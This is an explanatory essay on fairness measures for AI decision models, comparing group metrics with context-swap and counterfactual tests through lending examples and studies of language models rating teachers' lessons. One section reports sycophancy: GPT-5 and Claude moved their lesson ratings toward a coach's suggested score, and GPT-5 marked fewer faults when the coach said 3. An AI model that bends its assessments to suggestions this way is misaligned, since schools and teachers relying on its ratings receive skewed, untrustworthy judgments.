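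The two kinds of test also need different data. For demographic parity, a tester must know each person's group. Equalized odds and calibration also require the true label, which is often missing; for example, a bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. A context swap needs neither, but the tester must be able to run the model again on altered prompts. Group metrics can be calculated from a record of past decisions alone. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage of their approach, because companies often keep their scoring methods secret.

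This approach has a limitation, which Hardt and colleagues prove with two invented scores. The first combines an applicant's financial record with a fact that merely indicates their group, such as the language they speak at home. The second uses only income, which directly predicts repayment but happens to differ between the groups. With suitably chosen numbers, the scores, groups and repayments have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test based on those three quantities can distinguish the scores, even though only the first looks like profiling. A context swap could distinguish them, because editing the language in the file would change only the first score.

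Swaps have a blind spot of their own. Even without the group label, other details in a file often reveal a person's group, a problem that Hardt and colleagues call "redundant encodings". Postcodes, for example, can be closely tied to ethnicity. A model that rejects everyone from certain postcodes will pass a swap of the ethnicity label, since the postcodes stay the same, but it may produce a large parity gap. To detect this with a swap, the tester would have to think of changing the postcode, and then decide what else about the applicant should change with it. (Counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person would have got the same decision had their protected attribute been different, runs into this question directly.)

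A swap can test anything that fits in a prompt. A bank could in principle calculate parity between golfers and darts players, but it rarely records hobbies, and law and ethics seldom require equal approval rates for such groups. A loan officer's opinion or a random string of characters doesn't describe the applicant, so it can't be used to sort applicants into social groups, but a tester can easily change either one in the prompt.

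Group metrics and flip rates both depend on who is in the sample. Model A's parity gap would disappear if its next applicants had equal base rates across groups, even if the model stayed the same. Model C could develop a gap if branches wrote the flattering note for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. It would then approve 58% of group 1 and 52% of group 2. Among unqualified applicants, it would approve 16% of group 1 and 4% of group 2. Its flip rate would stay at 10%, because adding or removing the note would still change the decision for the same unqualified applicants. The flip rate would change, however, if fewer applicants were near the borderline.

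The tests differ most in how they handle real differences between groups. Any gap in approval rates violates demographic parity, even one that reflects a real difference in ability to repay. Equalized odds allows such a gap as long as it arises through the actual outcome, Y. A context swap doesn't compare groups, so its result doesn't depend on why their files differ. If past discrimination has left one group with worse credit records, a model can pass every swap test and still reproduce the disadvantage in full.

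### Are the answers less stable for some groups?

The two approaches can be combined by measuring context sensitivity separately for each group. Suppose a model approves men and women at equal rates, and rewording the applications changes 5% of the decisions about men and 15% of those about women, with as many approvals lost as gained in each group. The approval rates would stay equal, but decisions about women would depend more on wording. This disparity may arise without any prejudice in the training data. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) point out in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that people with dyslexia vary more in their spelling, so a model may serve them worse even if the data represents them proportionally.

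Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, tried to measure such differences. They took descriptions of people from a well-known census dataset and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Llama 2 13B rewrote the question as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man were asking about somebody else, and a small open model, OpenThinker2-7B, then predicted the answer. The researchers calculated how much the answers varied within each style and how far the distributions of answers differed between styles.

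| Style of the question | Accuracy | Variability of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 70% | 0.04 |
| White man | 70% | 0.11 |
| Black woman | 60% | 0.28 |
| Black man | 75% | 0.09 |

The supposed Black female style did worst on both measures, while the Black male style had the highest accuracy. In a second experiment, which used open-ended text with no right answers, the Black female style again had the most variable responses, at 0.69 compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for the others.

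These numbers are weak evidence about real Black women, because Llama 2 invented the styles. One rewrite that Zhong and colleagues print as an example is a crude caricature that begins "Hey girl" and ends with a refusal to use stereotyped language. It also leaves out the person's age, job, education and working hours, all of which the white male version of the same question kept. The prediction that followed was wrong, but the model no longer had the facts it needed. Zhong and colleagues present the pair as a comparison "with all facts held constant", but the facts plainly differ. If other rewrites lost information too, that could explain much of the gap.

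The formula is also flawed. Zhong and colleagues define variability within a style as the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer given the exact prompt. Strictly, this measures how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated and omits differences between wordings. Their question is a good one, but answering it convincingly would require prompts written by real people from each group and a check that every version contained the same facts.

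### Do different measures agree in practice?

Two studies of older models suggest that different measures of bias often don't rise and fall together, so a tester can't assume that the easiest one to run will stand in for the others.

Cabello and colleagues compared language models' stereotyped associations with differences in how well the models serve men and women, and found no consistent relationship. They tested 13 models from the generation of BERT, which Google released in 2018. They used three measures of how strongly each model linked "he" and "she" with 60 occupations. To measure service, they had each model fill in a missing word in a sentence and checked how often the result matched what men and women had written. RoBERTa-base, for example, was among the most biased models on one association measure but had the smallest gap between men and women on one of the two service measures.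 The association measures also often gave conflicting results.

Thirteen models are a small sample, and Cabello and colleagues report the signs of the correlations but not their sizes. Their thought experiment is more persuasive. It describes a country where northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners all write reviews. Southerners use "northern" as an insult, and northerners never use the word. A model trained on these reviews learns that "northern" is negative, which is a stereotype about northerners. Removing the association wouldn't make the model more accurate on northerners' reviews, and would make it less accurate on southerners' reviews. The people a text mentions and the people who write it are different groups, so a measure of how a model represents the people mentioned need not predict how well it serves the writers.

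Even measures with the same purpose can disagree. In *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) studied three benchmarks that prompt a model with text mentioning different groups and compare how hostile its continuations are. Across ten models, including GPT-2, the benchmarks' scores had an average correlation of only 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This is partly because the benchmarks cover different groups and define harm differently. But paraphrasing one benchmark's prompts also changed its scores substantially, so the measurement of group bias was itself sensitive to irrelevant wording.

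Zayed and colleagues then generated many paraphrases and searched for the combinations that made the benchmarks agree best. The correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.98. Averaging over paraphrases is sensible, but choosing them by the result is risky, because a search over many combinations will tend to find some agreement whether or not the resulting scores are more accurate.

Both studies used models that are long out of date, and newer models may show different correlations. But the disagreement between Models A, B and C follows from the definitions, so it doesn't depend on the technology.

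### A parallel in discrimination law

US employment law draws a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Swapping a protected attribute in a prompt provides evidence relevant to disparate treatment, and a gap in selection rates provides evidence of disparate impact.

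Anthis and Veitch find the reasoning behind a swap in two Supreme Court decisions. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death-penalty case, the Court held that a racial disparity in outcomes was not enough to prove discrimination and required evidence that race had played a part. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the Court used a "but-for" test to determine whether the outcome would have changed if the attribute had been different.

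The best-known numerical test for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule from the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978. It treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If Model A screened job applicants, its impact ratio of 0.67 would be below that threshold, even though it makes no errors. The employer would then have to justify its criteria.

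TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* had earlier reported that the White House was reviewing the proposal. Employers are still liable for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so comparisons of selection rates remain relevant in court.

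The agency also voted the same day to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report the demographics of their workforces, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Those reports did not cover the decisions of any particular hiring tool. Still, if companies collect less of this data, outsiders will find it harder to compare groups, while context swaps will be unaffected.

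New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated hiring tools and requires audits that compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, though this advice was about the department's work in general.

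A hiring tool that behaved like Model C would have an impact ratio of 1 in such an audit. An applicant rejected for lacking a flattering note would probably have no disparate treatment claim either, because such a note is not a protected attribute.

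## When do the two notions coincide?

A context-swap test and a parity-gap measurement can lead to different conclusions about whether the same lending model is biased. Under some conditions the two results must agree, but stating those conditions requires notation for what would have happened to the same applicant in other circumstances.

### Potential outcomes and causal graphs

For an applicant whose file mentions golf, Ŷ(golf) is the model's decision on the file as it stands, and Ŷ(darts) is the decision it would make if the file mentioned darts instead. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the difference between them is the effect of the context on this applicant. A bank that runs its model once per applicant sees only Ŷ(golf) for this applicant.

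A causal graph uses arrows to show what affects what. Suppose a person's income affects both where they live and whether they repay a loan:

postcode ← income → repayment

Postcode and repayment will be associated even though neither affects the other. Among people with the same income, the association disappears.

Arrows that meet have the opposite effect. Suppose illness and wealth each make it more likely that a person has a lab test:

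illness → lab test ← wealth

Illness and wealth may be unrelated in the whole population but will usually be related among people who had the test, because a poor person who had it probably had obvious symptoms. So looking only at similar cases can remove an association or create one, depending on which variables cause which.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For someone in group 1 with record x, this requires

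P(Ŷ[A←1] = y | X = x, A = 1) = P(Ŷ[A←2] = y | X = x, A = 1)

for every possible decision y, and the same holds for people in group 2. Ŷ[A←2] is the decision this person would have got as a member of group 2, after everything else in their record that depends on their group had changed too.

Calculating this requires a causal model, a set of equations that produce each fact in the record from the person's group and background factors U. The analyst infers U from the record, changes the group, and recalculates the record and the decision.

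One of their examples is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they drive no more aggressively. In a simple version, X = A + U, where X is a driver's taste for red cars, U is aggressiveness, and A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. A driver in the group with X = 3 has U = 2. If the same driver were outside the group, X would be 2.

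If the insurer bases its prediction on X alone, this driver pays more because of race. If it uses X − A, the prediction is 2 whatever the driver's race, which is counterfactually fair, so the fair insurer has to use race. A test that swaps the race label but leaves the car unchanged would misclassify both methods, because the prediction from X − A would rise from 2 to 3 and the prediction from X alone would not change.

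Kusner and colleagues saw something similar when they predicted law students' first-year grades. A predictor that used earlier grades and test scores, but not race or sex, still changed its predictions when they simulated a change of race, because race affects those grades and scores in their causal model. Simulating a change of sex made little difference because the link from sex to those grades and scores was weak.

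### Invariance to any context

Veitch and colleagues extended the idea from protected attributes to any information that shouldn't affect the answer. A model has counterfactual invariance if the answer to each individual case stays the same when the context changes. A weaker requirement, which Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, call intervention invariance, applies only to the distribution of answers over all cases:

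counterfactual invariance: Ŷ(a) = Ŷ(b) in every case

intervention invariance: P(Ŷ(a) = y) = P(Ŷ(b) = y) for every answer y

For a deterministic model making yes-or-no decisions, counterfactual invariance means a flip rate of zero, and intervention invariance means a signed mean shift of zero. In the earlier pet swap, the model approved 100 applications with each pet, but 40 decisions changed. If the pets caused those changes, the model has intervention invariance on these applications but not counterfactual invariance.

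*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an extreme case. A coin toss assigns each applicant a hidden trait of 0 or 1, and the context is also 0 or 1. A model that approves applicants whenever the trait and the context differ will approve half of them under either context, but changing the context reverses every decision.

A language model that gives different answers to the same prompt would fail a requirement that every pair of answers match. Kusner and colleagues preferred to compare the probabilities of each decision for a given person, which allows for this variation. Fawkes and Evans prove that the definitions of Kusner and Veitch are equivalent for a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

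### When the contexts are random

The simplest link between swaps and group metrics comes from random assignment. Let C be the context that a text actually has, and let E[…] be an average. The signed mean shift is

E[Ŷ(a)] − E[Ŷ(b)]

The demographic parity gap between texts with context a and texts with context b is

E[Ŷ(a) | C = a] − E[Ŷ(b) | C = b]

The shift averages over all the texts in both contexts, while the gap compares two different sets of texts. If a coin toss decides which context each text gets, the two sets don't differ systematically. Apart from chance, E[Ŷ(a) | C = a] then equals E[Ŷ(a)], and likewise for b, so the gap equals the shift. If every text appears once with each context, the gap and the shift are exactly equal.

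Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment assigned names at random, so the callback gap was both a parity gap between two groups of résumés and an estimate of the signed mean shift.

The earlier Model C, which responds to a flattering note from the branch, works the same way. Qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to have a note. The model approves 60% of files with a note and 50% of those without one, and adding the note to every file instead of none would also raise approvals from 50% to 60%. If branches wrote the note mainly for qualified applicants, its effect would be the same, but the approval gap between files with and without it would exceed 10 points.

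The equality therefore holds for a test set with randomly assigned labels. It doesn't carry over to a bank's real applicants, because the files of two social groups usually differ in more than the label.

### Splitting a real parity gap

For real applicants, the parity gap has two parts. Let Ŷ(1) and Ŷ(2) be the decisions on a file with the group label set to 1 or 2 and the rest unchanged. In practice the model sees group 1's files with label 1 and group 2's files with label 2. Adding and subtracting the approval rate that group 1's files would have with label 2 gives

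E[Ŷ(1) | A = 1] − E[Ŷ(2) | A = 2]

= (E[Ŷ(1) | A = 1] − E[Ŷ(2) | A = 1]) + (E[Ŷ(2) | A = 1] − E[Ŷ(2) | A = 2])

The first bracket is the effect of the label on group 1's files. The second is the difference between the two groups' files when they all carry the same label.

Model B, the lender that sets a lower bar for group 2, has these approval rates:

| | With label 1 | With label 2 |
|---|---|---|
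| Group 1's files | 60% | 73.3% |
| Group 2's files | 40% | 60% |

The bank sees only the 60% at the top left of the table and the 60% at the bottom right, so its parity gap is zero. The label contributes 60 − 73.3 = −13.3 points, which cancels the 73.3 − 60 = +13.3 points contributed by the difference between the files. A tester can measure both effects by rerunning the files with the other label to fill in the rest of the table.

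The split depends on which files are used to measure the label's effect. With group 2's files, the two parts are −20 and +20 points. Averaged over both groups, they are −16.7 and +16.7, which matches the signed mean shift of 16.7 points found earlier for all 600 files.

Researchers in causal fairness also split gaps between groups of people into parts, to find the effect of belonging to a group and not just of a label in a file. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) use three parts. The direct effect bypasses the other variables in the causal graph. The indirect effect runs through things that the group affects, such as education. The spurious effect comes from things merely associated with the group, such as age. This sense of "spurious" has nothing to do with whether a fact is relevant to the task. They stress that statistics about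 outcomes can't separate these parts even with unlimited data, because the same gap can arise in several ways.

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies such a split to a standard income dataset. It finds a gap of about 19 percentage points between women and men in the probability of a low income, and attributes about 16 of those points to the direct effect. That attribution depends on the assumed causal graph. If the graph omits a factor that links sex to income, the direct effect may include that factor's contribution. A tester can measure Model B's −13.3 points by editing the files, so that figure doesn't depend on a causal graph.

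A language model can also widen a gap at several stages if it fills in missing facts about people. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the stages by replacing real data with the model's output one step at a time. In an example about race and marijuana use, the model first supplies only people's answers about use, while their other details are real. Then it also supplies their education and income, and finally everything.

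Some parts of a gap may be acceptable. Okanović and colleagues let the user keep some of the routes through which a gap arises, much as the legal idea of business necessity permits some disparities. For example, an analyst might remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep differences that arise through education.

### Comparing similar cases

Cotta and Maddison define a requirement that lies between intervention invariance and counterfactual invariance. Let S be some further fact about each case. A model has stratified invariance if, among cases with the same S, changing the context leaves the distribution of answers unchanged:

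P(Ŷ(a) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(b) = y | S = s)

If S is the same for everyone, this is intervention invariance. The requirement gets stricter as S includes more about each case, and becomes counterfactual invariance once S includes everything that determines the answers. In the pet example, if the model favours homeowners with dogs and tenants with cats, sorting the applications into homeowners and tenants would reveal a shift in each set.

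The definition involves decisions that a bank normally never sees. Cotta and Maddison prove that ordinary records are enough if S is an "adjustment set". This means that among cases with the same S, the context a case happens to have carries no further information about its potential decisions, and that every context occurs at every value of S. Then

P(Ŷ(a) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | C = a, S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | C = a, S = s)

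The first step follows because the context carries no further information, and the second because Ŷ(a) is the actual decision whenever the context is a. The left-hand side is therefore the same for every context exactly when the right-hand side is. This means the model has stratified invariance if and only if its decisions are statistically independent of the context among cases with the same S.

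When the context is a group label, the condition is demographic parity if the adjustment set S is empty and equalized odds if S is the true label Y.

The lending examples show why the choice of S matters. The empty set is not an adjustment set there, because group 1's files contain more qualified people. Y is one, because within each level of Y, the files have the same potential decisions in both groups. Equalized odds is therefore the right test of whether the label affects decisions. Model A, which approves exactly the people who would repay, ignores the label and passes equalized odds but fails demographic parity. Model B uses the label and has the opposite results.

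The analyst must choose S from knowledge of how the data arose, and no test on the data alone can confirm the choice. Cotta and Maddison chose Y for a model that had to distinguish nurses from surgeons by their biographies, because a person's occupation shapes the biography's contents. For product reviews with helpfulness votes, they chose the empty set, because the text influences the votes and not the other way round.

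### Three settings and their metrics

Veitch and colleagues showed that the direction of cause and effect determines which metric a counterfactually invariant model must satisfy. Anthis and Veitch extended this result to fairness. Their theorem gives conditions under which a model is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies a particular group metric.

Here X* denotes the part of a person's record that the protected attribute doesn't affect. A counterfactually fair model can depend only on X*, so whether the two notions coincide depends on how X* relates to the person's group and to the label in the data. Anthis and Veitch work through three settings.

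**Measurement error.** A court wants to predict who will commit another crime, but its data cover only crimes that someone reported and prosecuted. Race affects whether a crime enters the records, but not whether a person commits one:

X* → crime → recorded crime ← race

The arrows meet at recorded crime, so X* and race are unrelated. Predictions based on X* then have the same distribution for every race, which is demographic parity.

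**Selection on the label.** A hospital wants to detect a disease from lab work, and its data include only people who had a test. Both illness and wealth make a test more likely:

X* – illness → lab test ← wealth

In the data, X* is related to wealth only because both are related to illness. Among equally ill people, the relationship disappears, and the model satisfies equalized odds.

**Selection on predictors.** A bank has data only on its own customers, and both people's finances and their group influenced whether they chose this bank:

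repayment ← X* → customer ← group

Among customers, repayment is related to group only through X*, so people with the same X* are equally likely to repay whatever their group. This gives calibration as long as the prediction keeps all the information in X* that bears on repayment. A model that approves people by coin toss ignores that information. It is counterfactually fair, but if the groups repay at different rates, the share of approved people who repay will also differ between groups.

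Anthis and Veitch checked the theorem on income data. They gave half the people an invented protected attribute that altered their recorded race, introduced the biases one at a time, and trained a counterfactually fair model on each dataset. The table shows the remaining gap on each metric, where 0 means the metric holds.

| Bias in the data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
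| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In each row, only the metric identified by the theorem holds. This confirms the mathematics, but Anthis and Veitch built the attribute and the biases themselves, so we can't infer from the experiment how often real data fit one of the three settings.

### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

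The association between group and label has to be "purely spurious", meaning that once the group is known, X* contains all the information about the label in a person's record. Lending could easily violate this condition. Suppose employers discriminate against group 2, which lowers its members' incomes, and lower incomes lead to missed repayments. Income then depends on the group and also helps predict repayment.

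Model A makes no mistakes, so it still satisfies equalized odds and calibration in this case. But suppose that discrimination explains the entire difference between the groups' base rates of 60% and 40%. Then at least 60 of the 180 people the model rejects in group 2 would have been able to repay, and would have got a loan, had they belonged to group 1, so the model is not counterfactually fair to them. Kusner and colleagues hold that even a perfect prediction of default is unfair if the outcome results from a person's group.

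The theorem also assumes that nothing outside the graph influences both the person's group and their record or label. Anthis and Veitch find this reasonable because other variables in such graphs rarely cause a person's race or sex.

A further assumption, called faithfulness, rules out effects that cancel exactly. Model B violates it, since its effects of −13.3 and +13.3 points add up to zero. Researchers usually accept the assumption because effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly by chance. It is least safe for models that someone has adjusted to satisfy the metric, because the adjustment can create the cancellation. A bank does this deliberately, for example, when it lowers its approval threshold for one group until the approval rates match.

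### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) go much further than Anthis and Veitch. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, they argue that every counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity, because it relies only on background factors, which are independent of the group. They also argue that a trivial modification makes any model that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. The modification treats the model's output as a background factor, which their criterion allows because the output is independent of the group. A new model that returns this output is then counterfactually fair.

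For Model B, this would mean treating each approval or rejection as a trait that the applicant would keep in either group. But changing the group label would change the decision for 100 of the 600 applicants, so the modification makes the model fair only if we assume those decisions stay the same. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their result depends on being free to choose the causal model, and they cite an earlier proof that the result fails when the causal model is given.

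Ricardo Silva, one of the four people who introduced counterfactual fairness, replied with *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He grants that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest causal graph, but argues that it doesn't in general. A counterfactually fair model can use facts that group membership doesn't affect but that are still associated with it. For instance, if one group is older, a model that uses age may approve the groups at different rates.

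Silva's main objection is to the claim that parity leads to counterfactual fairness. Suppose exam scores follow a bell curve in each group, and a model rates applicants by how far they are from their own group's average, in units of that group's standard deviation. The ratings then have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. (Rosenblatt and Witter use a rule like this as one of their benchmarks.)

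Suppose an applicant in group 1 has a rating of x. If they had been in group 2, their rating would have been ρx on average, with a variance of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the same person's ratings in the two groups. If ρ is 1, everyone would keep their rating, and the model is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0, a top applicant in one group could just as easily have been mediocre in the other. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody has a rating in both groups.

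Fawkes and Evans reach a similar conclusion about yes-or-no decisions. Suppose group membership is random and a model approves half of each group. Some people might be approved only as members of group 1, and others only as members of group 2. Equal approval rates imply that these two sets are the same size, but don't determine that size. Each could be empty, so that no decision depends on the group, or each could contain half the population, so that every decision does. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independence conditions limits how often decisions would stay the same if people's group membership changed.

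They also found that counterfactual fairness can be too demanding to be useful. If all the variables are discrete, such as categories or whole numbers, then in almost every causal model a fair prediction can use only facts that the protected attribute doesn't affect. For example, if race affects everything in a loan file, a lender must treat every file identically to be fair. The insurer that used X − A avoided this problem because its equation was exact enough to recover U.

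Silva is right that the two notions are not equivalent in general. But where the simple causal graph is plausible, Rosenblatt and Witter's first argument still gives a useful test. Unequal approval rates are then evidence that a model is not counterfactually fair, though we can conclude very little from equal rates.

### What editing a prompt can and can't show

Silva's ρ can't be known because no one can be observed living the same life in two groups. With a loan file, a tester can observe both Ŷ(1) and Ŷ(2), so measuring the label's effect doesn't require a causal graph or an adjustment set.

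Researchers who apply counterfactual fairness to language models therefore tend to redefine it. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, start from Kusner's definition but change only the demographic wording in a prompt. Because they study open-ended answers, they look for the same recommendations, assumptions and tone rather than identical text. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise compares inputs that are identical except for the attribute. These tests compare Ŷ(1) with Ŷ(2), whereas Kusner's definition compares Ŷ[A←1] with Ŷ[A←2], so the rest of the person's record may change too.

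It is often unclear how the rest should change. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has rated high-risk, and ask what it would mean for Bob to be White. He might have been born to White parents, or his parents might themselves have been born to White parents. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a different one, with different schools, jobs and encounters with the police. Each version gives him a different record, and Anthis and Veitch know of no established way to choose between them.

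One response is to generate the altered record with a language model, which may have learned relevant causal knowledge in training. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) discusses this approach, but treats the results as approximations because nobody can observe the true counterfactual. It also notes earlier proposals to require approximate fairness under several plausible causal models rather than just one.

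Even if a lender's decisions never change when a tester edits the race label, the applicants might have received different decisions if they had lived as members of another race.

This limitation mostly disappears when the context isn't a protected attribute. A branch employee's remark that an applicant was "a pleasure to deal with" did not affect the applicant's income or credit history, so the right comparison changes only the remark. The same is true of a teacher's diploma when the rating is for a lesson already taught.

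## How far does irrelevant context move a model's scores?

School systems often record teachers' experience and qualifications, so a school that asks a model to rate a lesson may also give it this information. Nam and Demszky measured how much it changes the model's ratings of lessons already taught.

### The teacher-rating study

The researchers used transcripts of American elementary mathematics lessons from the largest public collection that includes experts' scores of the teaching. More than 89% of those scores lie in the middle of the scale, so the researchers selected 669 test transcripts with a better balance of low and high scores.

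The models rated each lesson on seven dimensions. Three use a scale from 1 to 7: classroom management, instructional support (how well the teacher uses discussion to deepen understanding) and emotional climate. Four use a scale from 1 to 3: mathematical explanations, imprecise language, the handling of students' errors, and student engagement (how much students question and reason).

Three of the seven models were commercial: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The other four were small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), two from the Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

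Each context was a short statement placed before the transcript, in a positive and a negative version. For experience, the positive version was "This teacher has taught mathematics for over 10 years" and the negative was "This teacher has no prior years of teaching mathematics." Three more pairs described the teacher's formal education (six or more graduate-level classes in mathematics and how to teach it, or none), certification (a training programme at a named university, or no formal training) and educational attainment. A fifth pair gave the teacher's race and sex. The last two pairs described the person asking. In one, that person was either the teacher or a coach. In the other, the person was a coach who suggested either the highest rating or a 1.

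For each pair, Nam and Demszky calculated the signed mean shift, which is above zero if the positive version got the higher ratings. They also ran the prompt twice with no context, as a baseline for how much ratings vary by chance. These are the shifts for instructional support, in points, with an asterisk marking each statistically significant shift.

| Model | No context (baseline) | Experience | Formal education | Certification | Educational attainment | Asker's role | Asker's rating | White woman minus Black man |
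|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.01 | 0.91* | 1.48* | 0.39* | 0.13 | 0.12* | 0.70* | −0.52* |
| GPT-5 | −0.02 | 0.41* | 0.50* | 0.41* | 0.04 | 0.24* | 2.82* | −0.30* |
| Claude | 0.16* | 0.66* | 0.93* | 0.63* | 0.10* | 0.17* | 1.59* | −0.25* |
| Llama 3B | −0.19 | 0.49* | 0.89* | 0.33* | 0.17 | −0.01 | 1.05 | −0.63* |
| Llama 8B | 0.00 | 0.30* | 0.64* | 0.35* | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26* | −0.10* |
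| Qwen 3B | −0.02 | 0.39* | 0.76* | 0.46* | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.84* | −0.47* |
| Qwen 7B | −0.11 | 0.29* | 0.91* | 0.29* | 0.24* | 0.57* | 0.77* | −0.22* |

Experience, formal education and certification raised every model's ratings by at least 0.29 points, both here and on classroom management, where no model's ratings differed by more than 0.05 between two runs of an identical prompt. These shifts are too large and too regular to be noise, but some of the smaller ones may be noise. Claude's ratings rose by 0.17 points when the asker was the teacher, but they also differed by 0.16 between two identical runs. Across all seven models and seven dimensions, three of the 49 differences between identical runs were significant, about as many as chance should produce, though all three came from Claude.

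Educational attainment had little effect, probably because even in its negative version the teacher has a certificate in elementary mathematics. In every pair with a large effect, the teacher in the negative version lacks something basic, such as any training.

For comparison, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that upgrading an essay-grading model moved its scores by up to 13% of the scale, which would be about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 7. One sentence about a teacher's past can therefore move scores as much as upgrading the model.

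### Why the headline figure is 1.48 and not 2.82

Nam and Demszky found that including the asker's own rating in the prompt moved GPT-5's scores by 2.82 points on a 7-point scale and Claude's by 1.59. In the body of the paper, they equate the 2.82-point shift to a move from low quality to medium, or from medium to high. Their abstract, however, gives the largest shift on a 7-point scale as 1.48 points, which is the effect of formal education on Gemini's ratings of instructional support. That is the largest shift only if the asker's rating is excluded. The abstract doesn't mention this exception, although it lists prompts that invite sycophancy among the contexts tested.

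The two suggested ratings, 1 and 7, were six points apart, and GPT-5's ratings moved by nearly half that distance. An unknown coach's opinion may be worth something, but that is a lot of weight to give it when the prompt contains the whole transcript.

GPT-5 also did more than copy the coach's number. A high score on imprecise language is bad, because it means that the teacher often used mathematical terms wrongly. GPT-5's average score on this dimension was 1.11 points lower when the coach said they would rate the transcript as 3 than when the coach said 1. It apparently treated the 3 as praise for the lesson and marked fewer faults.

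A number in the prompt can shift a model's scores even when it doesn't come from the user. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, actually a random number below 4. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by an average of 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at 4 or above, the threshold for acceptance, fell by 22 percentage points.

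A second experiment in the teacher study averaged five runs per prompt. In it, the asker's rating moved Qwen 7B's ratings of instructional support by 3.22 points, compared with 0.77 in the table above. The difference is hard to explain, because averaging reduces noise but shouldn't change the expected shift. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as in how many answers were usable.

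### Student engagement and the length of the scale

Nam and Demszky expected the teacher's background to matter less for student engagement, which is mostly about what the students do, and it did. Formal education moved these ratings by at most 0.39 points, and experience by at most 0.18.

Part of the difference comes from the scale, which has a range of two points instead of six. Formal education moved Gemini's scores by 25% of the range on instructional support and 12% on engagement, so the effect was still about half as large on engagement. The asker's rating continued to have a large effect, moving GPT-5's scores by 1.08 points, or 54% of the range.

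Short scales also make some of the study's largest relative shifts look small. On the handling of students' errors, formal education moved Gemini's score by 1.01 points, or half the range, and the asker's rating moved GPT-5's by 1.51 points, or 76% of the range. GPT-5's shift on instructional support was larger in points, at 2.82, but covered only 47% of that scale's range.

### Race and sex

Nam and Demszky treated "a white woman" as the positive version and "a Black man" as the negative one because white women are the largest group among American teachers. To their surprise, all seven models rated the white woman's lessons lower on classroom management, instructional support and student engagement. Of the 21 differences, 16 were significant, and the largest was 0.63 points.

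Race seems to affect these scores more than sex does. Models other than Gemini rated white women's instructional support 0.14 to 0.39 points below Black women's. The differences between Black men and Black women were at most 0.22 points, and none was significant. It is unclear from this study whether the models marked white teachers down or Black teachers up, because it compared the labels only with each other, not with an unlabelled prompt.

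Gemini's demographic figures are inconsistent, so they call for more caution. On classroom management, the white woman scored 0.47 points below the Black man and 0.30 below the Black woman. The Black man should therefore have scored 0.17 points above the Black woman, but the reported difference is 1.01. The other models' figures are roughly consistent. Missing answers or separate runs might explain the discrepancy, and either could have affected Gemini's other results too.

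### What a parity audit would miss

Six of the seven contexts are not protected attributes, and those six produced the largest shifts on the 7-point scales. Like the flattering note that influenced Model C, they create no gap between men's and women's average ratings if they are equally common in both groups.

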